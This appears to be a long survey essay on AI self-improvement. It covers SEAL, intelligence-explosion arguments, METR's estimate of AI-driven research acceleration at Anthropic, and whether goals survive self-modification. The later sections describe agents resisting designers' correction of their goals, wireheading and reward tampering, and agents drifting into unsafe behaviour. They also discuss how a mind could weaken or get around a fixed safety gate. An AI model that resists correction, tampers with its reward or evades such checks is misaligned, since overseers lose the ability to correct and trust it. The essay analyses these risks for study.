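*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a method developed at MIT in which a language model helps to retrain itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of facts that follow from the passage. Ordinary training on this list changes the model's weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The model writes several self-edits for each passage, and further training makes it more likely to write ones like those that led to better answers.

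Each self-edit trains only a small add-on to the model, using a method called LoRA. LoRA keeps the weights in an original matrix fixed and trains two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. If the original matrix measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones measure 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, this means training about 131,000 weights instead of about 16.8 million. Testing one self-edit still takes 30 to 45 seconds, because it requires training and evaluating a new version of the model.

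Zweiger and colleagues tried this on a model with 7 billion weights, first with one passage at a time and then with 200 passages at once.

| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

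Rereading the passage hardly helped, but writing notes helped a lot. With one passage, learning to write better notes added another seven points and made the model's notes about as useful as those of the much larger GPT-4.1. With 200 passages, the gain was only three points.

In a second experiment, a model with about a billion weights chose how to train itself on visual puzzles, using settings and tools that people supplied. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after it learned to choose well. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training. With a training recipe designed by people, the model solved all eight.

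SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. A network stores many facts and skills in the same weights, so changing them to add one fact can damage others. When the model learned passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) reports a much more severe loss in its own test, where SEAL's accuracy on earlier passages fell to 1.3%. Rewarding a model for remembering as well as learning raised this to only 20.5%.

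Another remedy is to check each change before keeping it. *STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that measures how much a self-edit makes the model forget, and rejects or weakens the edit if the model forgets too much. The gate can protect only the skills it tests, and if a model has thousands of skills, it can't test them all after every edit.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a way to limit forgetting with less old material. Before training, the model writes new examples based on the few old ones it has kept, and records its own answers to them. The method then shrinks any change to the weights that would conflict with those answers. In tests on five models, it consistently reduced forgetting more than existing methods, including on benchmarks it had not used for training. Within one family of models, it prevented a larger share of the forgetting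 in larger models. This is encouraging for a large model that needs to change its weights repeatedly, though some forgetting remains.

SEAL comes closer to self-modification than the architecture searches do, because the model writes the self-edits that change it. It also gets better at writing useful ones. But *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program for changing a system, while SEAL's can only supply training data and settings to a fixed training procedure. People also provide the questions used to judge the self-edits. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while the passage is still in its context. It would then have to avoid asking only about material its self-edits already covered.

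## Do improvements build on one another or run out?

SEAL learned to write better self-edits, and Hyperagents seemed to improve faster in a new subject after practising on others. Both systems got better at improving, but neither experiment shows how long such gains can keep producing more.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that improvements would keep building on one another once a machine was capable enough. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this argument doesn't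 require a single program that rewrites its own code. A company whose AI models help to build their successors could produce the same feedback.

The argument depends on a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He accepted that it might be false, since a 10% gain in one generation might lead to only a 5% gain in the next. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment: how much more ability does a mind gain by using its new ability to improve itself again?

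### What happens when the gains grow or shrink

Suppose a mind's first round of changes makes it 10% better. Its ability after ten rounds depends heavily on how each gain compares with the one before.

| Size of each later gain | Ability after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Half the last | 1.21 times the original, and levelling off |
| Same as the last (10%) | 2.6 times |
| 1.2 times the last | 9.5 times |

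A larger first gain does not change this pattern. If the mind gained 20% in the first round and each later gain were half the last, its ability would still level off, at about 1.46 times the original.

A common model of this process assumes that ability A grows at a rate of

c × A^r

where c is a constant and r measures how strongly the mind's ability affects its rate of improvement. If r is 1, a mind that is twice as able improves twice as fast, so it grows by the same percentage every month. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as the mind improves, and if r is above 1, it rises. The next table follows three minds that all start with an ability of 1 and an initial growth rate of 10% a month.

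| r | After 5 months | After 9 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | No value |

The last mind has no value after 30 months because the formula gives it infinite ability in month ten. No real mind could reach that, so r would have to fall first. Yudkowsky gave an example of this kind of growth in 1996. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the researchers who design them start running on them. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

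Improvements never run out in this model, whatever the value of r. Even if r is 0, the mind gains the same amount every month. ASI-Arch's search behaved roughly like this, finding successful designs at a nearly constant rate. Gains can stop only if there is a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides r into two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on the search for new ones, which may get harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. The second is the feedback that Good described, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by 0.4% directly and by another 0.5% through more capable AI. Then r is 0.9, so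 growth slows even though AI contributes more than half of r. The first part alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so an intelligence explosion depends on how much the second part adds.

### Does ability come from a few insights or many facts?

Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson argued that a capable mind depends on a great many small pieces of knowledge, and that a few insights about architecture can't replace them. He pointed to Lenat, who had concluded from his work on EURISKO that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat then spent decades building Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand. If Hanson is right, a single mind that rewrites itself is unlikely to pull far ahead of everyone else, because most of the useful pieces will come from other people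 and systems.

Yudkowsky replied with the example of human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has similar parts, yet only humans have built rockets. Evolution produced better learners, who worked out for themselves how to build them. Hanson attributes much of the human advantage to culture, since people can build on what others have learned. But chimpanzees also live in groups, so something about human brains must have made that culture possible.

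Modern language models provide some support for each side. They have a fairly simple architecture and learned from text rather than from hand-entered facts, which counts against the approach Lenat took with Cyc. But they needed trillions of words, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fits Hanson's picture better. According to The Decoder, contributors made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, an average gain of about 4% per step. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work, and the contributors it interviewed said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. When METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 to spend on improving it, the models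 made only small contributions.

But the small steps still multiplied to 33. Hanson's argument is strong against the idea that one insight will transform a mind overnight, but weaker against the idea that a long series of modest gains could transform it, particularly if the mind is digital and can have thousands of copies looking for them at once.

### Limits on a mind that improves itself

In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) collected reasons to expect self-improving software to hit a limit. They include the difficulties with proof discussed earlier and limits from physics and information theory.

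The physical limits on computation are very distant. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. The highest estimate Sotala cites for running an emulation is 10^25. A mind could therefore improve enormously before reaching those limits, although engineering problems might stop it much sooner.

The limit from information theory applies to a program that rewrites itself without receiving anything from outside. Its original code determines its state after n steps, so the code and the number n are enough to describe that state. When n is a million, it adds only about 20 bits to the description. By this measure, the program gains hardly any information however long it runs.

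This measure does not capture ability, though. The rules of Go fit on a page, and in 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Perfect play follows from the rules, but working it out takes enormous computation. A closed mind could similarly get much better at mathematics or programming, but it could not discover facts that its starting knowledge does not imply. The lever-pressing machine, for example, could not have worked out from its axioms that its lever needed oil.

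### Waiting for experiments

To learn new facts, a mind has to observe the world or run experiments, and those may not speed up when its thinking does. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described the effect in 1967 for computers that divide their work between processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

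Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.8 days and the whole project takes 20.8, so the project is only 4.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, the 20 days of waiting would keep the project from being more than five times as fast.

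The usual reply is that a mind with plenty of time to think could design its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. If it needed only ten days of experiments, the project would take 10.8 days and the speed-up would be 9.3. The gain depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, results from small networks were a poor guide to which change would help a larger network most.

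AI research depends heavily on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. They also describe how a bottleneck could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. As that stage needs less computing, total efficiency rises quickly at first, but it can never more than double.

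Computing power could also limit the gains if new algorithms work well only in large models. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, an AI's capability equals the computing power used to train it multiplied by either that same amount or its algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Further improvements in the algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more computing power.

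Better models bring in more money for AI developers, which pays for more chips and data. This feedback already operates, but building a data centre takes much longer than editing a program.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from existing data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if it would continue with no growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. That requires the product of three numbers to exceed 1:

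1. The return on research. The efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year while research effort also tripled, so they set this at 1.
2. The increase in research effort from one extra ECI point. They had almost no direct evidence for this number.
3. The response of capability to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

The second number therefore has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to raise research productivity by that much.

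To see whether this was happening, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the older model's time did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which makes the product about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger.

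The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, which strengthens their conclusion for that period. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the earlier ones did. The other two numbers are also uncertain. In a separate note for METR (2026), two of the authors called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

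Productivity is hard to measure even inside a company. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from the same figure that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

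### METR's measurement of Anthropic

Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. In September, Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI.

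METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) put the overall acceleration at a factor of about two. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose across Anthropic's models, including several unreleased ones, before and after October 2025. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

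The result depends on how METR does the comparison. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case its scores understate their ability.

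METR combined this measurement with the other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Staff on the project disagreed, but most held this view.

It is harder to work out how much of the acceleration comes from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Much of the public evidence for the 80% estimate comes from what staff said about their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees using the most capable internal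 model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey of such self-estimates, citing its sample size and framing among other problems. But even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. By Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times as fast would only double the speed of the whole.

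### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say only that it saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

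Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risk showing other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions affect the evidence that would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration will continue. Outsiders can discuss the benchmark trend, but they have to rely on METR's judgement about bottlenecks.

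### Do the findings conflict?

METR's central figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. The two estimates also cover different periods, since Anthropic's August report dealt with the models it had in July. However, METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

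There is no direct conflict with Cunningham and colleagues either, because they ask what would happen if outside inputs stopped growing, and Anthropic's have not. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work than the last, if enough extra workers share the task and build on one another's results. AI labour can grow quickly, as it did at OpenAI, where the share of research computing that went to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. METR's doubling therefore does not show that r is above 1.

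Still, newer evidence makes the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues look less reassuring. Anthropic's staff reported about twice the productivity gain from the latest internal model as from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort really doubled, and the new model is less than about five ECI points ahead of Mythos 5, effort would have risen by more than 15% per point. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether it did, and self-reported productivity is a poor measure of research effort.

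Thezvi suggests that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes the recent acceleration will continue, which is the point in dispute. AI was also still mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR cautioned that the measured acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier work. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to come first in such easily checked tasks. An AI system could then become much better at speeding up training code while making little progress at deciding which research is worth doing.

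## Would the mind's goals survive its own changes?

Each time a mind improves itself, it could also change its goals, by accident or on purpose. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would try to prevent such changes by protecting their utility functions. An agent judges actions by how well they serve its present goals, and a successor with different goals would probably serve the present ones badly.

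Suppose an agent values solved problems and nothing else. It solves 80 problems a month and is considering a change that would make it value praise instead. It predicts that it would then pick problems that impress people, solve only 30 a month, and receive a lot of praise. The changed agent would count this as a success. But the present agent makes the decision, and by its standards 30 is worse than 80, so it rejects the change.

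Omohundro gave a starker example in a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). If a book-loving agent acquired the goal of burning books, it would work against what it used to want. He expected such agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, because even a slight change of goal could affect everything they did afterwards.

The argument allows exceptions because it depends on consequences. If people praised the agent only for solved problems, and caring about praise made it work harder, the change might raise its output to 90 a month, and the agent would have good reason to accept it. Omohundro lists three exceptions. In the most interesting one, which he credits to Shulman, an agent might give itself a real desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and reveal this desire to deter attackers. An agent might also delete parts of a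 large utility function that it never expects to use, or have an unusual goal that refers to the utility function itself.

### Which agents keep their goals?

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Their agents can replace their own utility functions at any step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. If γ is 0.9 and each step is a month, a constant monthly utility of s is worth s / (1 − 0.9), or 10s, in total.

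They compare three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges each future month by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent judges by its present utility function but assumes a change will not affect its behaviour. A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but correctly predicts how it will behave after the change.

Suppose the problem-solving agent scores 0.8 a month if it keeps its goal. If it switches to valuing praise, it will score 0.95 by the new goal but only 0.3 by the old one.

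| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 9.5 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 8 | 3 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent could do even better by adopting a function that scores every outcome as 1, which is worth the maximum of 10. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it send a command instead of a move. The command permanently sets the agent's utility to 1. The agent then never has to win another game and only needs to stop anyone from changing the function back.

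The ignorant agent has no such temptation, but it may damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between a good change and a bad one.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, all its later versions will choose equally well by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that such an agent will not modify itself if it only makes changes that bring a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, because its utility function does not penalise self-modification as such.

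So Omohundro's argument works for an agent that foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present goals. But under the theorem, such an agent keeps whatever goal it starts with. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent given the wrong goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct that goal. And if its designers meant it to learn better goals by updating its utility function, it will want to turn that learning off.

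### Feeling successful without succeeding

A mind can keep its goal and still fall into wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains pressed a button for stimulation and refused food. Omohundro describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing or changing its goal. Changing the register would achieve nothing if the robot's goal were to win games.

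Sotala gives the example of an upload that relieves its stress about its friends dying by creating a delusion that they are always alive. Afterwards it may see nothing that needs fixing. An upload that judged this edit by its present goals would refuse it if it wanted its friends to be alive, but the delusion would work if it wanted the stress to stop. Grieving people usually want both, so an upload may be more vulnerable to such edits than an agent with a single well-defined goal.

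Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" more narrowly, for an agent that tampers with the evidence or reward it receives, and their theorem does not cover this. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied such tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by imagining a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. They considered four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. An agent that seeks reward would use the box to give itself the maximum reward. An agent that wants to see certain things would show itself those things, and an agent that wants to predict its observations would make them predictable. Only an agent that wants to learn as much as possible would avoid relying on the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has made up.

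The reward-seeker does not have to be certain that the box works. Let p be the probability that it does, and r the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which generously assumes a full reward if there is no working box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time p exceeds

1 / (2 − r)

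If its usual reward is 0.5, a two-thirds chance is enough.

An agent that has secured the maximum reward can lose it only if something alters the agent. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified world that can rewrite the agent's code, an ideal reward-seeker would behave exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They also note that a Gödel machine's design would not prevent it from using a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own observations. If the machine's axioms define utility as the reward it receives, it could prove that using the box is an improvement.

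A possible remedy is to define the agent's goal in terms of the world. The agent builds a model of the world from its observations and applies its utility function to the model, so faking an observation does not make the world better by the agent's standards. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but says an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

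### When small mistakes grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always makes the best choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if its choices fall slightly short. Their agent's plan may cost it up to ε of its total expected utility, as judged at the start. It can rewrite itself in any way at any time, it discounts the future, and nobody corrects it. By step t, the expected loss from then on can be as large as

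min(ε / γ^(t−1), 1 / (1 − γ))

The loss can grow because of discounting. If γ is 0.9, everything the agent could achieve from month 45 onwards is worth up to 10 to the version running in that month, but only 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, to the version running in month 1. An agent that makes errors of up to 0.1 might therefore install a successor that becomes useless in month 45. The first version would consider this a small mistake, even though it would lose everything the agent could have achieved from then on. A more patient agent, with a γ of 0.99, could not make such a mistake about anything before month 689.

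Tětek and colleagues found that three other flaws do not get worse over time: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs and the wrong discount factor. An agent with one of these flaws that otherwise chooses perfectly will not make a change that looks harmful by its own nearly correct standards. The losses can still be large. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, beliefs that are wrong by one percentage point could reduce total utility by up to about 1.65 out of a possible 10.

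These are worst cases, and we can't tell from the model how likely they are. Real mistakes might partly cancel out, and people might intervene. But every real agent makes imperfect choices, so the theorem for perfect agents guarantees little in practice. The danger is greatest when designers add discounting only to make planning easier and care about the distant future more than their agent does.

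### Changes that make a mind harder to correct

Self-modification can also damage a mind's ability to learn, including from people who try to correct it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which a change raises an agent's score now but weakens the conditions it needs to learn reliably. The danger comes from too much flexibility, which the paper measures by VC dimension (the largest number of examples that a learner can fit whatever the correct answers are).

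Suppose the delivery planner uses the time of day to predict whether a bridge will be congested. It fits a curve to past observations and predicts congestion whenever the curve is above zero. A polynomial curve with 20 adjustable numbers can fit any 20 observations made at different times, even if the answers came from coin tosses. A perfect fit to 20 observations would therefore be no evidence that the curve can predict tomorrow's congestion. But if the planner judged changes by how well they fitted past data, adding more adjustable numbers would never look harmful.

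Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that an agent keeps its guarantee of learning from a limited amount of data if and only if there is a fixed limit on the combined flexibility of everything it could become. This guarantee is demanding because it covers every possible source of data. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, the structure of real problems may let a mind learn well without it.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this result to safety training, since human corrections are also a limited set of examples. If people tell the planner 20 times not to use a closed road, a planner that has become too flexible might memorise those 20 roads and keep using other closed roads. It would pass any test based on the original corrections without having learned the rule.

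### What happened to self-evolving agents

Nobody can read a utility function out of a language model, so experimenters have to look for changes in its behaviour. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the safety of several systems before and after they improved themselves at ordinary tasks.

In one experiment, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote notes on useful strategies. In another, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving the workflow, or order of steps, that an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B used for programming. The researchers then asked both agents to write harmful code. They also tried a simple remedy, telling the first agent to treat its notes as reference material and decide for itself, and the second to consider safety when it combined answers.

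| Agent and measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| New memory: harmful request succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow: harmful request succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The language models were frozen in both experiments, so the notes and the workflow caused the decline. The new workflow produced three answers independently and combined them. This looked harmless, but the combining step tended to favour detailed answers, and when the request was harmful, a more detailed answer could be more dangerous.

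Changing a model's weights also made it less safe. In a method called Absolute-Zero, a model invents its own programming tasks and trains itself to solve them. Every Absolute-Zero model that Shao and colleagues tested became less safe, and the decline was gradual over the 200 training steps they tracked. It happened even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

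Memory can have a more sudden effect. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60. This resembles the switch from solved problems to praise, except that the agent never considered whether to switch. The researchers used only ten test questions at a time, but a larger experiment supports the result. They gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, with no memories of earlier cases, and saw no unsafe responses. After they added memories written to make a harmful shortcut look successful, 71.8% of responses were unsafe on average. Telling the models to treat the memories only as reference material reduced this to 51.4%.

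Shao and colleagues also found that agents built or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of tests on average. But they did not compare these agents with ones that had not built their own tools, so this result is stronger evidence of careless programming than of drift.

It is harder to say whether any of these agents changed its goals. The agents with new notes or workflows might have returned to their old behaviour if someone had removed them, while retraining makes a more lasting change. In either case, the systems got better at their tasks without being rewarded for staying safe.

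### Remedies and what they cost

Sotala suggests that a mind could try to prove that a change leaves its goals intact. In *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) challenged researchers to build systems with human-friendly values that provably survive even recursive self-improvement. Besides overcoming the obstacle from Löb's theorem, researchers would have to state those values precisely enough for a proof, which nobody knows how to do for a language model. The proof would also guarantee that any mistake in the stated values survived.

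Sotala's other suggestion, testing modified copies, does not require a formal definition of the goals. But it takes a lot of computing, a variant may game the tests, and harm may appear only later, as it did with the refund agent. To catch a slow decline, testers should compare each version with the original, not just the previous one. Suppose each change lowers the share of harmful requests an agent refuses by one percentage point, and the testers allow a drop of up to two points between versions. Every version would pass, but after 30 changes the share would have fallen by 30 points.

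A third option is to keep part of the mind unmodifiable, as Lenat did with EURISKO's protected code. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose a fixed gate that accepts a change only if the new version performs better on separate test data by a set margin and stays within a fixed limit on flexibility.

This makes learning more reliable, but it also rules out some real improvements. Suppose a mind starts with an error rate of 30%, the lowest rate possible within the limit is 10%, and each accepted change has to cut the rate by at least two percentage points. The gate can then accept at most ten changes, and it will reject any gain smaller than two points.

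The mind must also be unable to alter the gate, because a mind that wants higher scores has a reason to weaken it. People could enforce the gate from outside, or a second gate could protect the first, but then the second would need protection too. Wang, Dorchen and Jin do not claim to have solved this. Omohundro doubted that any barrier would stop an intelligent agent that wanted to get around it. An agent that cannot edit its own code could build another agent to do the work, or add an editable layer on top of the fixed one. He therefore thought designers should focus on giving the agent the right goals.

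But if the designers get the goals wrong, the agent will defend the wrong goals. A fixed gate therefore seems worth having while people can still enforce it. They can in most current experiments, because they control the model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents.

### Should goals stay the same?

Preserving a mind's first goals is desirable only if those goals were good enough to keep. People often change what they care about and are glad they did. A student who only wants to win arguments may come to care more about finding out who is right. That change would have looked like a loss if the student had judged it only by the wish to win. A society that accepted slavery might have been pleased to make its values permanent.

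That does not make every change an improvement. The refund agent picked up its new habit from one lucky rating, without learning anything about what its customers or employer needed. The student's change is easier to defend if it came from good arguments, but a persuasive person could also use bad arguments to talk the student into a bad change. A mind would need some way to tell good changes from bad ones, and its present goals may be a poor guide.

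A mind might be able to grow without replacing its utility function if its goal refers to something it still has to learn. Suppose the delivery planner's goal is to give customers what they want, and it thinks they are equally likely to want fast deliveries or punctual ones. A guess has a one-half chance of being right, but the planner can find out by asking, so its present goal gives it a reason to keep learning and accept correction. This avoids the problem Everitt and colleagues described, in which an agent turns off its own learning to protect its goals. But the planner still needs a rule for working out what customers want, and if the rule is to look for high ratings, it may end up giving refunds to everyone.
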